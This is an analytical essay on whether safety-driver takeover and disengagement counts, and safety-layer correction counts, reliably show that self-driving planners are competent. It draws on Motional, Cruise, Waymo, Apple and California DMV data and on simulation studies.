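Companies and journalists often treat a low override count as evidence that the planner drives well. A competent planner, for this purpose, drives safely and lawfully and reaches its destination without holding up everyone else. The argument from a low count to competence has three premises:

1. An incompetent planner often creates situations that need an override.
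2. The overseer overrides the planner when necessary, and seldom otherwise.
3. The driving in the sample is representative of the driving the planner will have to do.

If all three are true, an incompetent planner would probably have collected many overrides, so a planner with few is probably competent.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely a low count is with a competent planner than with an incompetent one. Suppose a competent planner needs, on average, one override every 1,000 miles and an incompetent one needs five. If the overseer makes every necessary override and no others, the chance of 1,000 miles without an override is e^(−1), or 37 percent, for the competent planner and e^(−5), or 0.7 percent, for the incompetent one. A clean record is then 55 times more likely with the competent planner. But if the overseer catches only one in five of the incompetent planner's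 errors, both planners average one override per 1,000 miles, and a clean record is no evidence of competence.

Unnecessary overrides instead weaken the reverse inference, from many overrides to incompetence.

### Four planners in Las Vegas

The premises are most plausible when one team tests several planners with the same kind of car in the same area. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, describe such a test by the self-driving company Motional. The team drove 536 miles on public roads in Las Vegas with four planners, which controlled the car's speed along its lane:

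- DriveIRL generates a standard set of candidate trajectories and picks the one that a learned model scores as most human-like.
- DriveIRL-Safe adds a rule-based filter that first removes candidates that look unsafe.
- MCTS, short for Monte Carlo tree search, simulates the results of many sequences of speed changes.
- TreeIRL uses the tree search to generate candidates and the learned model to choose among them.

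The table gives the results, with takeover counts and 95 percent Poisson intervals calculated from the published rates. The test team manually flagged slow and uncomfortable driving, while software detected harsh braking from the car's motion.

| Planner | Miles | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover (interval) | Miles per slow-driving event | Miles per discomfort event | Miles per harsh braking |
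|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 (1.1–2.0) | 5.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 (4.0–12.7) | 2.8 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| MCTS | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 (4.7–13.8) | No events | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 (10.8–32.0) | 134.2 | 2.4 | 9.6 |

Takeover counts are at their most useful in a comparison like this one. A few hundred miles were enough to show that TreeIRL needed far fewer takeovers than DriveIRL. Its lead over MCTS is less certain, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 4 percent of the time. Crash counts could not have distinguished the planners on these roads, because the safety driver was there to prevent crashes. TreeIRL also did well on most of the other measures, so it did not get its low count by driving slowly.

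The comparison still has weaknesses. The team used different software to smooth the trajectories of the two DriveIRL planners than for the other two, because each pair drove better that way. The safety drivers also used their own judgement about when to take over, and Tomov and colleagues found by resimulation that a substantial number of takeovers were not needed to prevent a collision. In 717 detailed simulations per planner, the rate of front collisions ranged only from 0.03 to 0.05 per run, a much smaller spread than in the takeovers. Tomov and colleagues defend the takeover count as a measure of how safe the car feels to a passenger, which is a reasonable use but a narrower one than measuring safety.

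They also describe TreeIRL as close to two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL on the road, but the ratio for all safety takeovers is about 12.5. The difference is hundredfold only for takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead.

A count can also track one planner's progress as it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) describes a planner for a drifting vehicle. A safety layer corrected the planner heavily early in training and less later, as the planner's steering became smoother. Because the safety layer and task stayed the same, the most likely explanation is that the planner improved.

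Even a sound comparison applies only to driving like that in the test. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained planners in simulation on either a roundabout or an intersection in the German city of Aachen. Without a safety layer, their best group had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map it had trained on, and its rate on the other map was about 12 times as high, at 0.59.

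### A planner that crawls

A planner could drive at 15 mph on a 35 mph road and wait at every junction until nobody is near. It would block traffic, but the safety driver would see no danger and the safety layer would have nothing to correct. The first premise fails because this kind of incompetence seldom creates a situation that requires an override.

The Las Vegas results show a milder version of this. DriveIRL-Safe and MCTS had nearly the same takeover rate, so they look about equally good by that measure alone, but the test team flagged DriveIRL-Safe for slow driving 31 times in 88 miles and never flagged MCTS for it in 116 miles.

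Safety layers can make a car more hesitant too. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tested a planner that had learned from 300 hours of human driving, with and without a rule-based fallback layer. In simulation, the layer cut collisions by 95 percent, but the car fell well behind the human driver's pace more often, 277 times per 1,000 miles compared with 214 without the layer.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports a more extreme example from simulated teams of robots. It tested an existing training method that penalises robots for approaching obstacles. One setting was so crowded that robots could hardly cross it without approaching something. Robots trained with this method collided in only 4.7 percent of episodes there, but none reached its goal.

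A company can fix part of this problem by counting remote assistance for stuck cars as well as takeovers. A car that is merely slow never receives assistance, so the company also needs to measure speed or progress, as the Las Vegas team did.

### A good planner under a strict layer

A strict layer can cause the opposite error by giving a good planner a high override count, as with the planner that follows at 30 metres under a layer requiring 40. This doesn't undermine the inference from few overrides to competence, but it means a good planner can rank below a worse one that runs under a more lenient layer.

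Experiments show that safety layers often step in when no crash is coming. In 100 simulated cases of vehicles crossing an intersection, reported in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), the layer prevented every collision but also stepped in during some cases that would have ended safely without it. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a study of drones in narrow mazes, the layer corrected about two fifths of a trained controller's proposals. Following the layer's rule ensures safety, but a proposal can break the rule and still be harmless.

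Removing overrides one at a time can show which ones mattered. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) does this for a recorded scene in which another vehicle enters the car's path as it approaches a red light. The original planner crashes in simulation, but with three brief corrections it gets through safely. All three would count equally in the layer's log, but removing either of the first two causes a crash, while removing the third only reduces the gap between the vehicles.

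### Errors the layer cannot see

A planner that errs only where the layer has no rule or no information will have no overrides on its record. The second premise then fails in the more dangerous direction, because the overseer doesn't override the planner when it should.

In *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers*, Ögretmen, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a planner to overtake a blocking opponent on a simulated racetrack. Their safety layer replaces trajectories that leave the track or that the car physically cannot follow. It cannot check for collisions with the opponent, because that would require predicting the opponent's movements, and their planner is designed to work without such predictions. With exact measurements, every planned trajectory was feasible, so the layer would have had nothing to correct. Yet against the most aggressive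 opponent, the planner crashed in about 8 percent of attempts.

When Ögretmen and colleagues added errors to the opponent's measured speed, about 15 percent of runs without the layer ended in an infeasible trajectory. The layer fixed all of these, but the crashes with the opponent remained. Its activations therefore reflected infeasible trajectories well but gave no information about the crashes.

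A safety layer can also have complete information but lack the relevant rule. Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles on a German roundabout with their own planners, running above a safety layer. The planners had no collisions in 115 km of simulated driving. But in one scene, a planner entered in front of a circulating car, which had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. The human driver in the recording had waited 5.4 seconds for that car and two others, which had the right of way. The layer allowed the entry because its rules cover collisions and lane boundaries but not right of way.

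The planners did this regularly. They entered ahead of a car 1.4 seconds away half the time, while human drivers did so half the time when the car was 3.9 seconds away. The vehicles in the simulation share their positions and routes, which makes small gaps safer than they would be among human drivers. But a planner that habitually fails to yield is not competent in ordinary traffic, even if it has few activations.

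### Crediting the planner with the layer's work

A bad planner can also have a record with no crashes if a safety layer keeps correcting its commands. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests a deliberately undertrained planner in four traffic scenarios. The planner averaged between 7 and 28.6 collisions per scenario without the safety layer and had none with it.

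Vitelli and colleagues similarly found that planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving were unstable on their own, but with the fallback layer, collisions stayed close to zero however little data the planner had learned from. This is a good reason to install the layer, but it also means that the car's collision record can't be used to tell a well-trained planner from one trained on little data.

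Counting activations can expose the problem. During more than 150 miles of road tests in San Francisco, Vitelli and colleagues' fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 percent of the driving time. Their conclusion that the planner drove safely more than 90 percent of the time assumes that the layer detected every unsafe command. In their simulations, it missed some failures, such as driving too close to the lane boundary just as an oncoming vehicle changed speed.

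Counting only human takeovers overstates the planner's competence even more. In Las Vegas, adding the safety filter to DriveIRL cut takeovers per mile by 79 percent. The filter improved the system as a whole, but the learned model that chose among the trajectories stayed the same.

### A heating study that separates the credit

The most detailed attempt to divide credit for safety between a controller and the layers that override it concerns building heating rather than driving. In *Who Earns the Safety?*, Wang (2026) tested controllers that try to keep simulated buildings within a comfortable temperature range. Each controller's command passes through two layers. The first makes the smallest change needed to satisfy a control barrier function (CBF), a rule that limits how much of its remaining margin the building may lose in one step. The second, a runtime guard, keeps commands close to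 combinations in a log of safe operation and blocks physically inconsistent ones.

Wang measured violations with a model that predicts the next temperature. If h is the predicted margin to the nearest limit, the violation is max(0, −h), so it is zero inside the comfortable range and grows with the distance outside it. Wang calculated the violation for both the original and corrected commands. Each layer's correction is the size of the change it makes, and the total correction is the sum of the two.

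The study compared a rule-based controller with three kinds of learned controller: a neural network with about 6,900 parameters, one with 408, and one with about 400 that includes a small quantum circuit. One version of each learned controller only imitated logged commands. For the other version, Wang added a penalty for CBF corrections and terms for comfort, energy use and staying within the guard's limits. Each controller ran for 60 one-day episodes.

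| Controller | Violation before correction | Violation after correction | CBF correction | Guard correction | Total correction | Discomfort (K) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.736 | 0.302 | 0.516 | 0.000 | 0.516 | 0.528 | 499.0 |
| Large network, imitation | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.504 | 0.590 | 0.100 | 616.8 |
| Large network, trained against corrections | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.229 | 0.236 | 586.4 |
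| Small network, imitation | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.129 | 0.340 | 0.469 | 0.100 | 616.2 |
| Small network, trained against corrections | 0.053 | 0.363 | 0.121 | 0.138 | 0.259 | 0.591 | 560.9 |
| Quantum, imitation | 0.048 | 0.316 | 0.140 | 0.189 | 0.329 | 0.525 | 537.9 |
| Quantum, trained against corrections | 0.043 | 0.305 | 0.138 | 0.123 | 0.261 | 0.514 | 588.7 |

The small network's results show that a correction score can be badly misleading. Training with a penalty on corrections cut the network's total correction by 45 percent, from 0.469 to 0.259, but violations rose from 0.029 to 0.053 before correction and from 0.050 to 0.363 after it. The controller also used less energy, so it may have just heated the building less. The new training changed several things at once, so the penalty on corrections may not have caused the increase in violations.

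The guard's correction fell from 0.340 to 0.138, while the CBF correction barely changed, from 0.129 to 0.121. About 96 percent of the apparent improvement therefore came from staying within the guard's limits. Wang warns that this alone is not evidence that a controller has learned to operate safely.

Surprisingly, the table also shows higher violations after correction than before for every learned controller, probably because the guard keeps commands close to the log even when another command would suit the temperature better. Only the rule-based controller's violations fell, from 0.736 to 0.302. Among the learned controllers, the two with the most correction, the imitation versions of the classical networks, had the lowest violations afterward.

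In a partial layer-off test, Wang then removed the runtime guard but left the CBF layer on. The large network trained to avoid corrections, which had the lowest total correction in the table, began giving physically absurd commands. Its energy use rose from 586 kWh to 2.6 million kWh.

The quantum controller trained to avoid corrections did better in the test than its imitation version. Its violations before correction were 0.333 lower with the guard off, but only 0.0055 lower with the guard on. The guard had hidden most of the difference, probably by keeping the building out of the conditions in which the imitation version did badly.

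Wang concludes that the quantum controller learned to be safer, and the comparison with its imitation version supports this. Wang also claims that it relies on the layers less than any other learned controller, but in the table both classical networks trained against corrections have lower totals. With the guard on, the small imitation network also had far fewer violations after correction.

### Testing the planner without its layer

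Xu and colleagues ran a full test of simulated driving with the safety layer off. They first gave ten planners that collided often more training with the layer on, penalising each correction it made. The layer then changed 6.1 percent of commands instead of 13.7 percent. Collisions with the layer off fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. Traffic also moved faster, so the planners had not become safer by stopping.

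Here the correction count showed that the planner had improved, but it understated by how much. Corrections fell by 55 percent, while collisions with the layer off fell by 95 percent. There were now about ten times as many corrections for each collision the planner would have had alone, so each correction was weaker evidence that the planner would have crashed.

Xu and colleagues' planners became much safer, while Wang's small network committed more violations. Judged only by corrections, however, the two seem to have improved by similar amounts. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring what the controllers did before correction or with the layer removed.

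Training with a safety layer can also leave a controller dependent on it. Gadipudi and colleagues trained simulated robots with a standard learning algorithm and a safety layer that prevented collisions. When they removed the layer, the robots reached all their goals but collided in 98.3 percent of episodes. The layer had hidden the consequences of unsafe commands, as in the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues describe. It had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so they had no experience of escaping from one.

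Other studies found similar dependence. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that controllers trained with a safety layer committed more violations when run without it than conventionally trained controllers did. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) attributes an agent's risky behaviour in a lane-keeping task to relying on its safety layer. But this dependence is avoidable. When Gadipudi and colleagues also taught their robots to imitate the layer's responses to artificial near-collisions, the robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes run without the layer.

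A planner arguably doesn't need to be safe alone if the car will never drive without its safety layer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives this argument a mathematical basis. It proves that if the layer prevents every violation and restricts the planner no more than necessary, training with the layer in place leads in the long run to the best driving that the safety rules allow, even if the planner doesn't know the rules.

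This is a good argument for judging the car as a whole, but real layers do not meet the theorem's conditions. Vitelli and colleagues' planner had 91.5 collisions per 1,000 simulated miles without the fallback layer and 4.6 with it, so about 5 percent remained. If that share stayed constant, a planner with half as many collisions without the layer would have 2.3 with it. *GuardAD* (2026) reports that a larger share remained for a language-based driving model. In 20 trials per condition with a pedestrian rushing into the road, the collision rate was 65 percent without the guard and 40 percent with it.

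Most tests with the layer off are simulations, because on public roads somebody has to do the layer's job. In Las Vegas, the safety driver did it and had to take over from the unfiltered DriveIRL 45 times in 64 miles.

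## Whether the counts predict crashes

After a company removes the safety driver, it can no longer count takeovers, but it can see how the car drives with nobody at the wheel to correct it. If takeover counts measure safety, cars that needed few takeovers in testing should then have few crashes.

### What a count would have to predict

If takeover counts are useful, a company's takeover rate in testing should predict its driverless crash rate on the same roads. Companies with lower takeover rates should crash less often than their rivals, and a company whose takeover rate falls should crash less often than before. Crashes during testing are a poor substitute for driverless crashes because the safety driver is there to prevent them.

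In the earlier example of 10,000 situations, the planner does something dangerous in 10, and the driver catches nine. Suppose half of dangerous situations end in a crash when nobody steps in.

| | Takeovers | Crashes with the safety driver | Crashes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 29 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Planner makes half as many dangerous errors | 24.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Less attentive driver | 15 | 2.5 | 5 |

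With the less attentive driver, there are about half as many takeovers and five times as many test crashes, even though the planner is equally dangerous. Test fleets with fewer takeovers could therefore have more crashes even if their planners were equally good. So neither a weak nor a strong relationship between takeovers and crashes in test data would prove whether takeovers predict driverless crashes.

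### Why miles drive both numbers

Early research on California's reports mostly related crashes to miles driven. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) covers 460,097 automated miles and ten accidents from September 2014 to November 2015. Nine of the accidents involved cars from Google's project, now Waymo. Monthly accidents correlated with monthly miles at 0.73 overall but at 0.49 for Google alone, which narrowly misses the usual 5 percent significance level. The running totals of accidents and miles correlated at 0.98. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) extends the data to 26 accidents in 1.09 million miles and gives a correlation of 0.986 between the running totals.

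The correlations between running totals are very weak evidence that the counts predict accidents. A running total can only go up, so any two that grow fairly steadily will have a correlation close to 1. Total accidents would correlate almost as strongly with the fleet's total spending on cleaning.

Monthly counts have a milder version of the same problem. If a fleet drives M miles in a month, with d takeovers and c crashes per mile, the expected counts are dM and cM, so both rise in months with more driving. Suppose a fleet drives 50,000 miles in half of its months and 150,000 in the other half, with an average of one takeover every 1,000 miles and one crash every 50,000. Even if takeovers and crashes are otherwise unrelated, their monthly counts will have a correlation of about 0.57. Dividing both counts by miles reduces the correlation to zero.

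Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, also found that monthly crashes closely tracked miles driven by cars with safety drivers in San Francisco from 2020 to 2022. Crashes per mile rose very slightly over that period, while the statewide disengagement rate in Kohanpour and colleagues' data fell by more than half. These opposite trends are only weak evidence that disengagement counts predict crashes poorly, because the two rates cover different areas and mixtures of companies.

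### Crashes that follow a takeover

Another approach is to compare disengagements with crashes. Favarò, Eurich and Nader found one accident per 178 disengagements. According to *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, Boggs and colleagues' later data included 124 crashes, or one for every 1,289 disengagements. Most of the disengagements in the later data came from the two companies that reported every human takeover in the same few words, so the sevenfold difference does not mean that disengagements had become safer.

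Most test crashes involve no takeover beforehand. In the 2017 study by Favarò and colleagues, the driver had taken over before only six of the 26 accidents, and the system had not handed back control before any of them. The test car was not at fault in 22 of the 26 accidents.

Song, Chitturi and Noyce's *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car was driving itself until the crash or until a disengagement shortly before it. In 92 percent of them, another road user ran into the test car. Of the 41 disengagements, 19 were precautions taken by the driver, 16 were responses to a reckless road user, three were due to an unwanted movement by the car, and none were due to a fault in its perception, hardware or software.

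Takeover counts and test-crash counts mostly cover different events. If another driver hits the test car from behind at a red light, that counts as a crash but involves no takeover. If the planner fails to brake for a van, an attentive safety driver will usually take over and prevent the crash.

Song and colleagues report that a collision immediately followed 68 percent of the disengagements in their data, but they selected only sequences that ended in a crash. Chen and Shladover describe the 68 percent as the share of disengagements that occurred when a collision was otherwise imminent, which data selected this way cannot show.

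The later study *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic* modelled three outcomes: a disengagement with a crash, a disengagement without one, and a crash without a disengagement. System faults and the actions of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. The study concludes that disengagements are part of how these cars stay safe. That is reasonable for a single event, since a driver who takes over in time prevents a crash. But the model compares only events, so it can't show whether a fleet with more disengagements per mile will have more crashes per mile.

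The best early evidence for the count comes from takeovers that Google had already classed as safety-related. Dixit and colleagues report that the company simulated the 69 such takeovers in its first report and found that 13 would have ended in a collision, or one every 33,000 miles. That rate is at least a forecast of how often the cars would have crashed without a driver taking over. The nine real accidents could not provide such a forecast, because other drivers were at fault in all of them.

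### The same companies ranked twice

Song and colleagues' crash rates can be compared with the disengagement rates from Hong and colleagues' totals, though the two cover different periods. The 95 percent Poisson intervals for the crash rates were calculated from the published counts.

| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles, Dec 2017–Nov 2019 | Crashes per million test miles, 2015–2019 (interval) |
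|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.083 | 15 (12–20) |
| Cruise | 0.120 | 67 (54–82) |
| Pony AI | 0.225 | 10 (1–38) |
| Zoox | 0.593 | 40 (11–102) |

Cruise had the second-lowest disengagement rate but the highest crash rate, more than four times Waymo's. Apple, which accounts for most of the disengagements in Skokan and Mareček's data, had one crash in 88,283 miles.

Where Cruise drove probably explains part of the gap. According to an article republished by Consumer Watchdog, the company drove more than 125,000 of the 131,676 miles in its 2017 report in San Francisco. Cruise had 21 of the state's 27 self-driving crashes in that period, and in September and October it reported more crashes than disengagements. The company attributed this partly to the city's complex traffic. Dense traffic gives other drivers more chances to hit a test car, but it should also create more situations where the planner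 needs a takeover, so it doesn't easily explain Cruise's low disengagement rate.

### Cruise in 2022 and 2023

Cruise reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with a safety driver in 2022, or one every 96,000 miles. Skokan and Mareček's figure for Waymo in the same year works out to about one every 16,000 miles. Nine events give only a rough estimate, but even the low end of the 95 percent interval, one every 51,000 miles, is about three times Waymo's distance.

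Both companies were also starting to carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver, so their crash rates there can be compared. The table gives Chen and Shladover's results, which exclude freeways, with Cruise's two driverless permits combined.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139,048,544 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Self-driving cars with safety drivers, 2020–2022 | 9,206,603 | 145 | 15.7 |
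| Waymo without a driver, September 2022–August 2023 | 994,842 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise without a driver, March 2022–August 2023 | 727,066 | 44 | 60.5 |

Anyone who had used the 2022 disengagement reports to predict whether Cruise's or Waymo's driverless cars would crash less would have picked the wrong company. Cruise looked about six times better than Waymo on disengagements but was about four times worse on driverless crashes, a gap far too large to be due to chance. However, the cars may have driven in different neighbourhoods and at different hours, and most of these crashes were minor, with injuries in only two of Cruise's 44.

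In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Later that month, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. The department said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information about its technology. The second reason is about the company's conduct, which no measure of driving could have predicted. A California State Assembly paper lists Cruise as having lost both permits.

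A safety driver would probably have stopped the car before it dragged anyone. The year's report would then have included one more disengagement, counted the same in the rate as a precautionary tap on the brake.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's crash record fits its disengagement count much better. The company had one of the lowest disengagement rates for years, and its driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had to report even slight contacts to the federal regulator, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

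On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. The judgements are subjective and the mileage comes from Waymo, but the researchers would have had to overlook about two thirds of the reportable crashes for Waymo's true rate to match the human one. Waymo itself claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

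Teoh and colleagues left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during those years. The 68 percent figure therefore does not measure how safely the cars drive on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in 2025.

### The freeway order of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways, effective 11 November. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both commercial service and driverless testing.

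The department called the driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department had already imposed restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo paused freeway rides that month, filed a federal recall in June that described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and resumed the rides later in the year.

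Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, and said it was working with the state to resume freeway service. Its service on ordinary streets and its freeway testing with specialists at the wheel continued. The order remains in effect until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problems, and as of 18 November the department had given no timeline.

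### What two companies can show

Cruise had an excellent disengagement rate and a poor driverless record, while Waymo had a very good disengagement rate and a very good crash record on city streets. Two companies are too few to establish or rule out a correlation. There are not many more to study in California, where only three companies have ever received a permit for commercial service without a driver, according to the State Assembly paper.

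The freeway incidents show how an average can hide one severe kind of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner needs a takeover every 10,000 miles for ordinary reasons, or 100 per million miles. It also meets a closed work zone every 50,000 miles and drives into one in ten of them, which adds two takeovers per million miles. If the next software version cut the ordinary takeovers by a tenth, the total would fall from 102 to 92, even though the cars would endanger road workers as often as before.

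Driving into a work zone can also be missing from crash rates, because it adds nothing to the number of crashes if the cars hit nobody. The failure can repeat quickly because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. For example, three of Waymo's cars entered the same closure on one day.

### Measuring a fleet with no safety driver

A driverless car has no one at the wheel to take over, and California's old disengagement reports left out commercial service, where most driving now happens. According to the State Assembly paper, Waymo has driven 61.5 million commercial miles since 2023, compared with about 9 million test miles by all companies in the 2025 reporting period.

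Crashes per mile are the main replacement for disengagement counts, but they are hard to calculate. The federal regulator requires companies to report crashes but not miles, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Because companies had filed updates and duplicates, they also had to reduce 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, and then exclude about a quarter of those incidents. They consider reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow. Since June 2025, the federal reporting thresholds have been closer to those for human drivers, which should help.

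Estimates of how often human drivers crash vary more than a hundredfold. Dixit and colleagues used 0.5 crashes per million miles, from a database that covers only state, US and interstate roads. Song and colleagues used 4.4 for passenger cars nationwide. Uber's San Francisco drivers reported 15.5, which is probably too low because drivers don't report every scrape. Research for Cruise put the city's ride-hail drivers at about 65, which Chen and Shladover suspect is too high because it may count some crashes twice. Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as human drivers by Uber's figure, but slightly less often by Cruise's.

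Insurance claims avoid some of these reporting problems. Chen and Shladover describe a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that found no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million driverless miles, compared with 3.26 property damage claims per million miles for human drivers. However, the human rate relies on estimated annual mileage, and the study combined San Francisco with Phoenix, where driving is very different.

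California's new reports of stuck vehicles and police notices also cover commercial fleets, and they can record failures that cause no crash. A car that stops inside a work zone and needs a person to move it would appear in the stuck-vehicle reports, but one that drives in and out again would be recorded only if an officer saw it and wrote a notice.

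## How a company can lower the count without improving the planner

California published every company's disengagements once a year, so companies had a reason to want a low count whether or not it predicted crashes. A company could lower its count without improving the planner by driving easier miles, having its safety drivers wait longer before taking over, reporting fewer kinds of event, moving its driving to a permit or automation level that didn't require reporting, replacing takeovers with remote help, or making its safety software less sensitive. Public records document some of these changes, while critics have only argued that others are possible.

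### How a published count can reward unsafe testing

Companies published little else about their progress, so the press ranked them by these reports, despite a warning from the California DMV as early as 2019. In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, Koopman argues that this competition makes testing more dangerous. A company that tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt is at a disadvantage if its next round of funding may depend on its disengagement rate. Koopman expects that people under pressure will let borderline cases go and convince themselves that this is safe enough, though he does not accuse companies of deliberately taking risks.

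In one hypothetical example, a company has told its test driver to keep disengagement numbers low. Late at night, the car runs a red light. The driver sees no cross traffic and lets the car continue. The company has no disengagement to report, although the planner has made a serious error.

Koopman adds that good decisions can raise the count. A company's rate will probably go up in the week it starts driving in the rain, or after it trains its drivers to be more careful. He wants states to stop requiring disengagement reports and to encourage measures of how safely companies test.

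Templeton made a similar case in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (December 2019). He argues that the public's interest is in the safety of the testing, while the reports are meant to measure the quality of the prototypes, and do so poorly.

### Easier miles and slower takeovers

A company can lower its takeover rate by driving easier miles. Koopman's extreme example is a car that circles an empty block at 4 a.m. in good weather. If a car has had ten takeovers in 10,000 miles, another 10,000 miles like that with no takeovers would halve its rate. The evidence that companies have chosen easy miles for this purpose is weak. The law firm Fenwick (2020) reports that some companies accused competitors of driving easier miles over time to appear to be progressing, but it names no company and gives no figures. The state's data can't settle the question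 because they don't break down mileage by road type.

Some companies have also made their test driving harder. Aurora said that in a typical mile in 2019 its vehicles met about three times as many cars and nearly ten times as many pedestrians as in 2018, according to VentureBeat. Its disengagement rate fell only from 11.5 to 10.6 per 1,000 miles, which may greatly understate its progress. A company may also choose easy roads for a good reason, since starting there and moving to harder ones later is a sensible way to test.

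A company could also tell drivers to wait longer before taking over, though this too is mostly an argued possibility. In the earlier example, a driver catches nine of 10 dangerous errors and makes 20 unnecessary takeovers. If the driver waits longer and makes only 10 unnecessary takeovers, then under the same bell-curve assumption the driver will catch about 8.6 of the dangerous errors. The count falls 36 percent, from 29 to 18.6, even though the test is more dangerous, because the number of dangerous errors the driver misses rises from 1 to 1.4.

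Cruise's 2019 report comes closest to a documented case. VentureBeat reports that the company had 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of the year and 25 in 502,755 miles in the second. Its distance per disengagement rose from about 7,600 miles to 20,100, too large a change to be chance. Cruise attributed the change to upgrades and revamped testing procedures. So by its own account, at least part of the drop had a cause other than the planner. But Cruise gave no indication that drivers waited longer to intervene, and the new procedures may have made testing safer.

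### Apple's change of definition

One documented way to lower the count is to report fewer kinds of disengagement. Until June 2018, Apple reported every kind, including ordinary software warnings. From July, it reported only "important disengagements". Apple's definition, as quoted by Consumer Watchdog, covers disengagements in situations that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the rules of the road. The first row of the table is calculated from Apple's totals for the year.

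| Period | What Apple reported | Disengagements | Miles | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 report, up to June | Every kind | About 69,500 | About 23,600 | About 2,900 |
| 2018 report, from July | Important ones only | 28 | 56,135 | 0.5 |
| 2018 report, total | Both | About 69,500 | 79,745 | 872 |
| 2019 report | Probably important ones only | 64 | 7,544 | 8.5 |

Between the two annual reports, Apple's rate fell by 99 percent, from 872 to 8.5. Almost all of the 2018 disengagements came from the months before the change, when the rate was nearly 6,000 times as high as afterwards. No planner improves that much in a month. If Apple used the narrower category throughout 2019, its rate actually rose 17-fold after the change. Someone comparing the annual figures would therefore see a huge improvement when the only like-for-like comparison points to a decline. (The decline may not be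 the planner's fault either, since Apple drove very little in 2019 and could have been testing something harder.)

MacRumors pointed out in *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) that Apple would rank much better if other companies used thresholds like its new one for counting disengagements. Each company chose its own threshold, so outsiders could not check whether this was true.

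Apple had a reasonable case for the change. It explained the new category in its filing and, as AppleInsider reports, called its earlier disclosures "over-inclusive". The new category was also close to the state's definition, which never required companies to report routine takeovers. More than a year earlier, Apple had publicly asked the state to amend or clarify the reporting rules because it worried about the press coverage that inconsistent reports could produce. MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017) predicted that the proposal would reduce the information in the reports, while The Drive, citing Reuters, predicted that it would release more. Apple's count also did not stay low, since the company filed most of the state's disengagement reports for 2022.

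### Miles that nobody had to report

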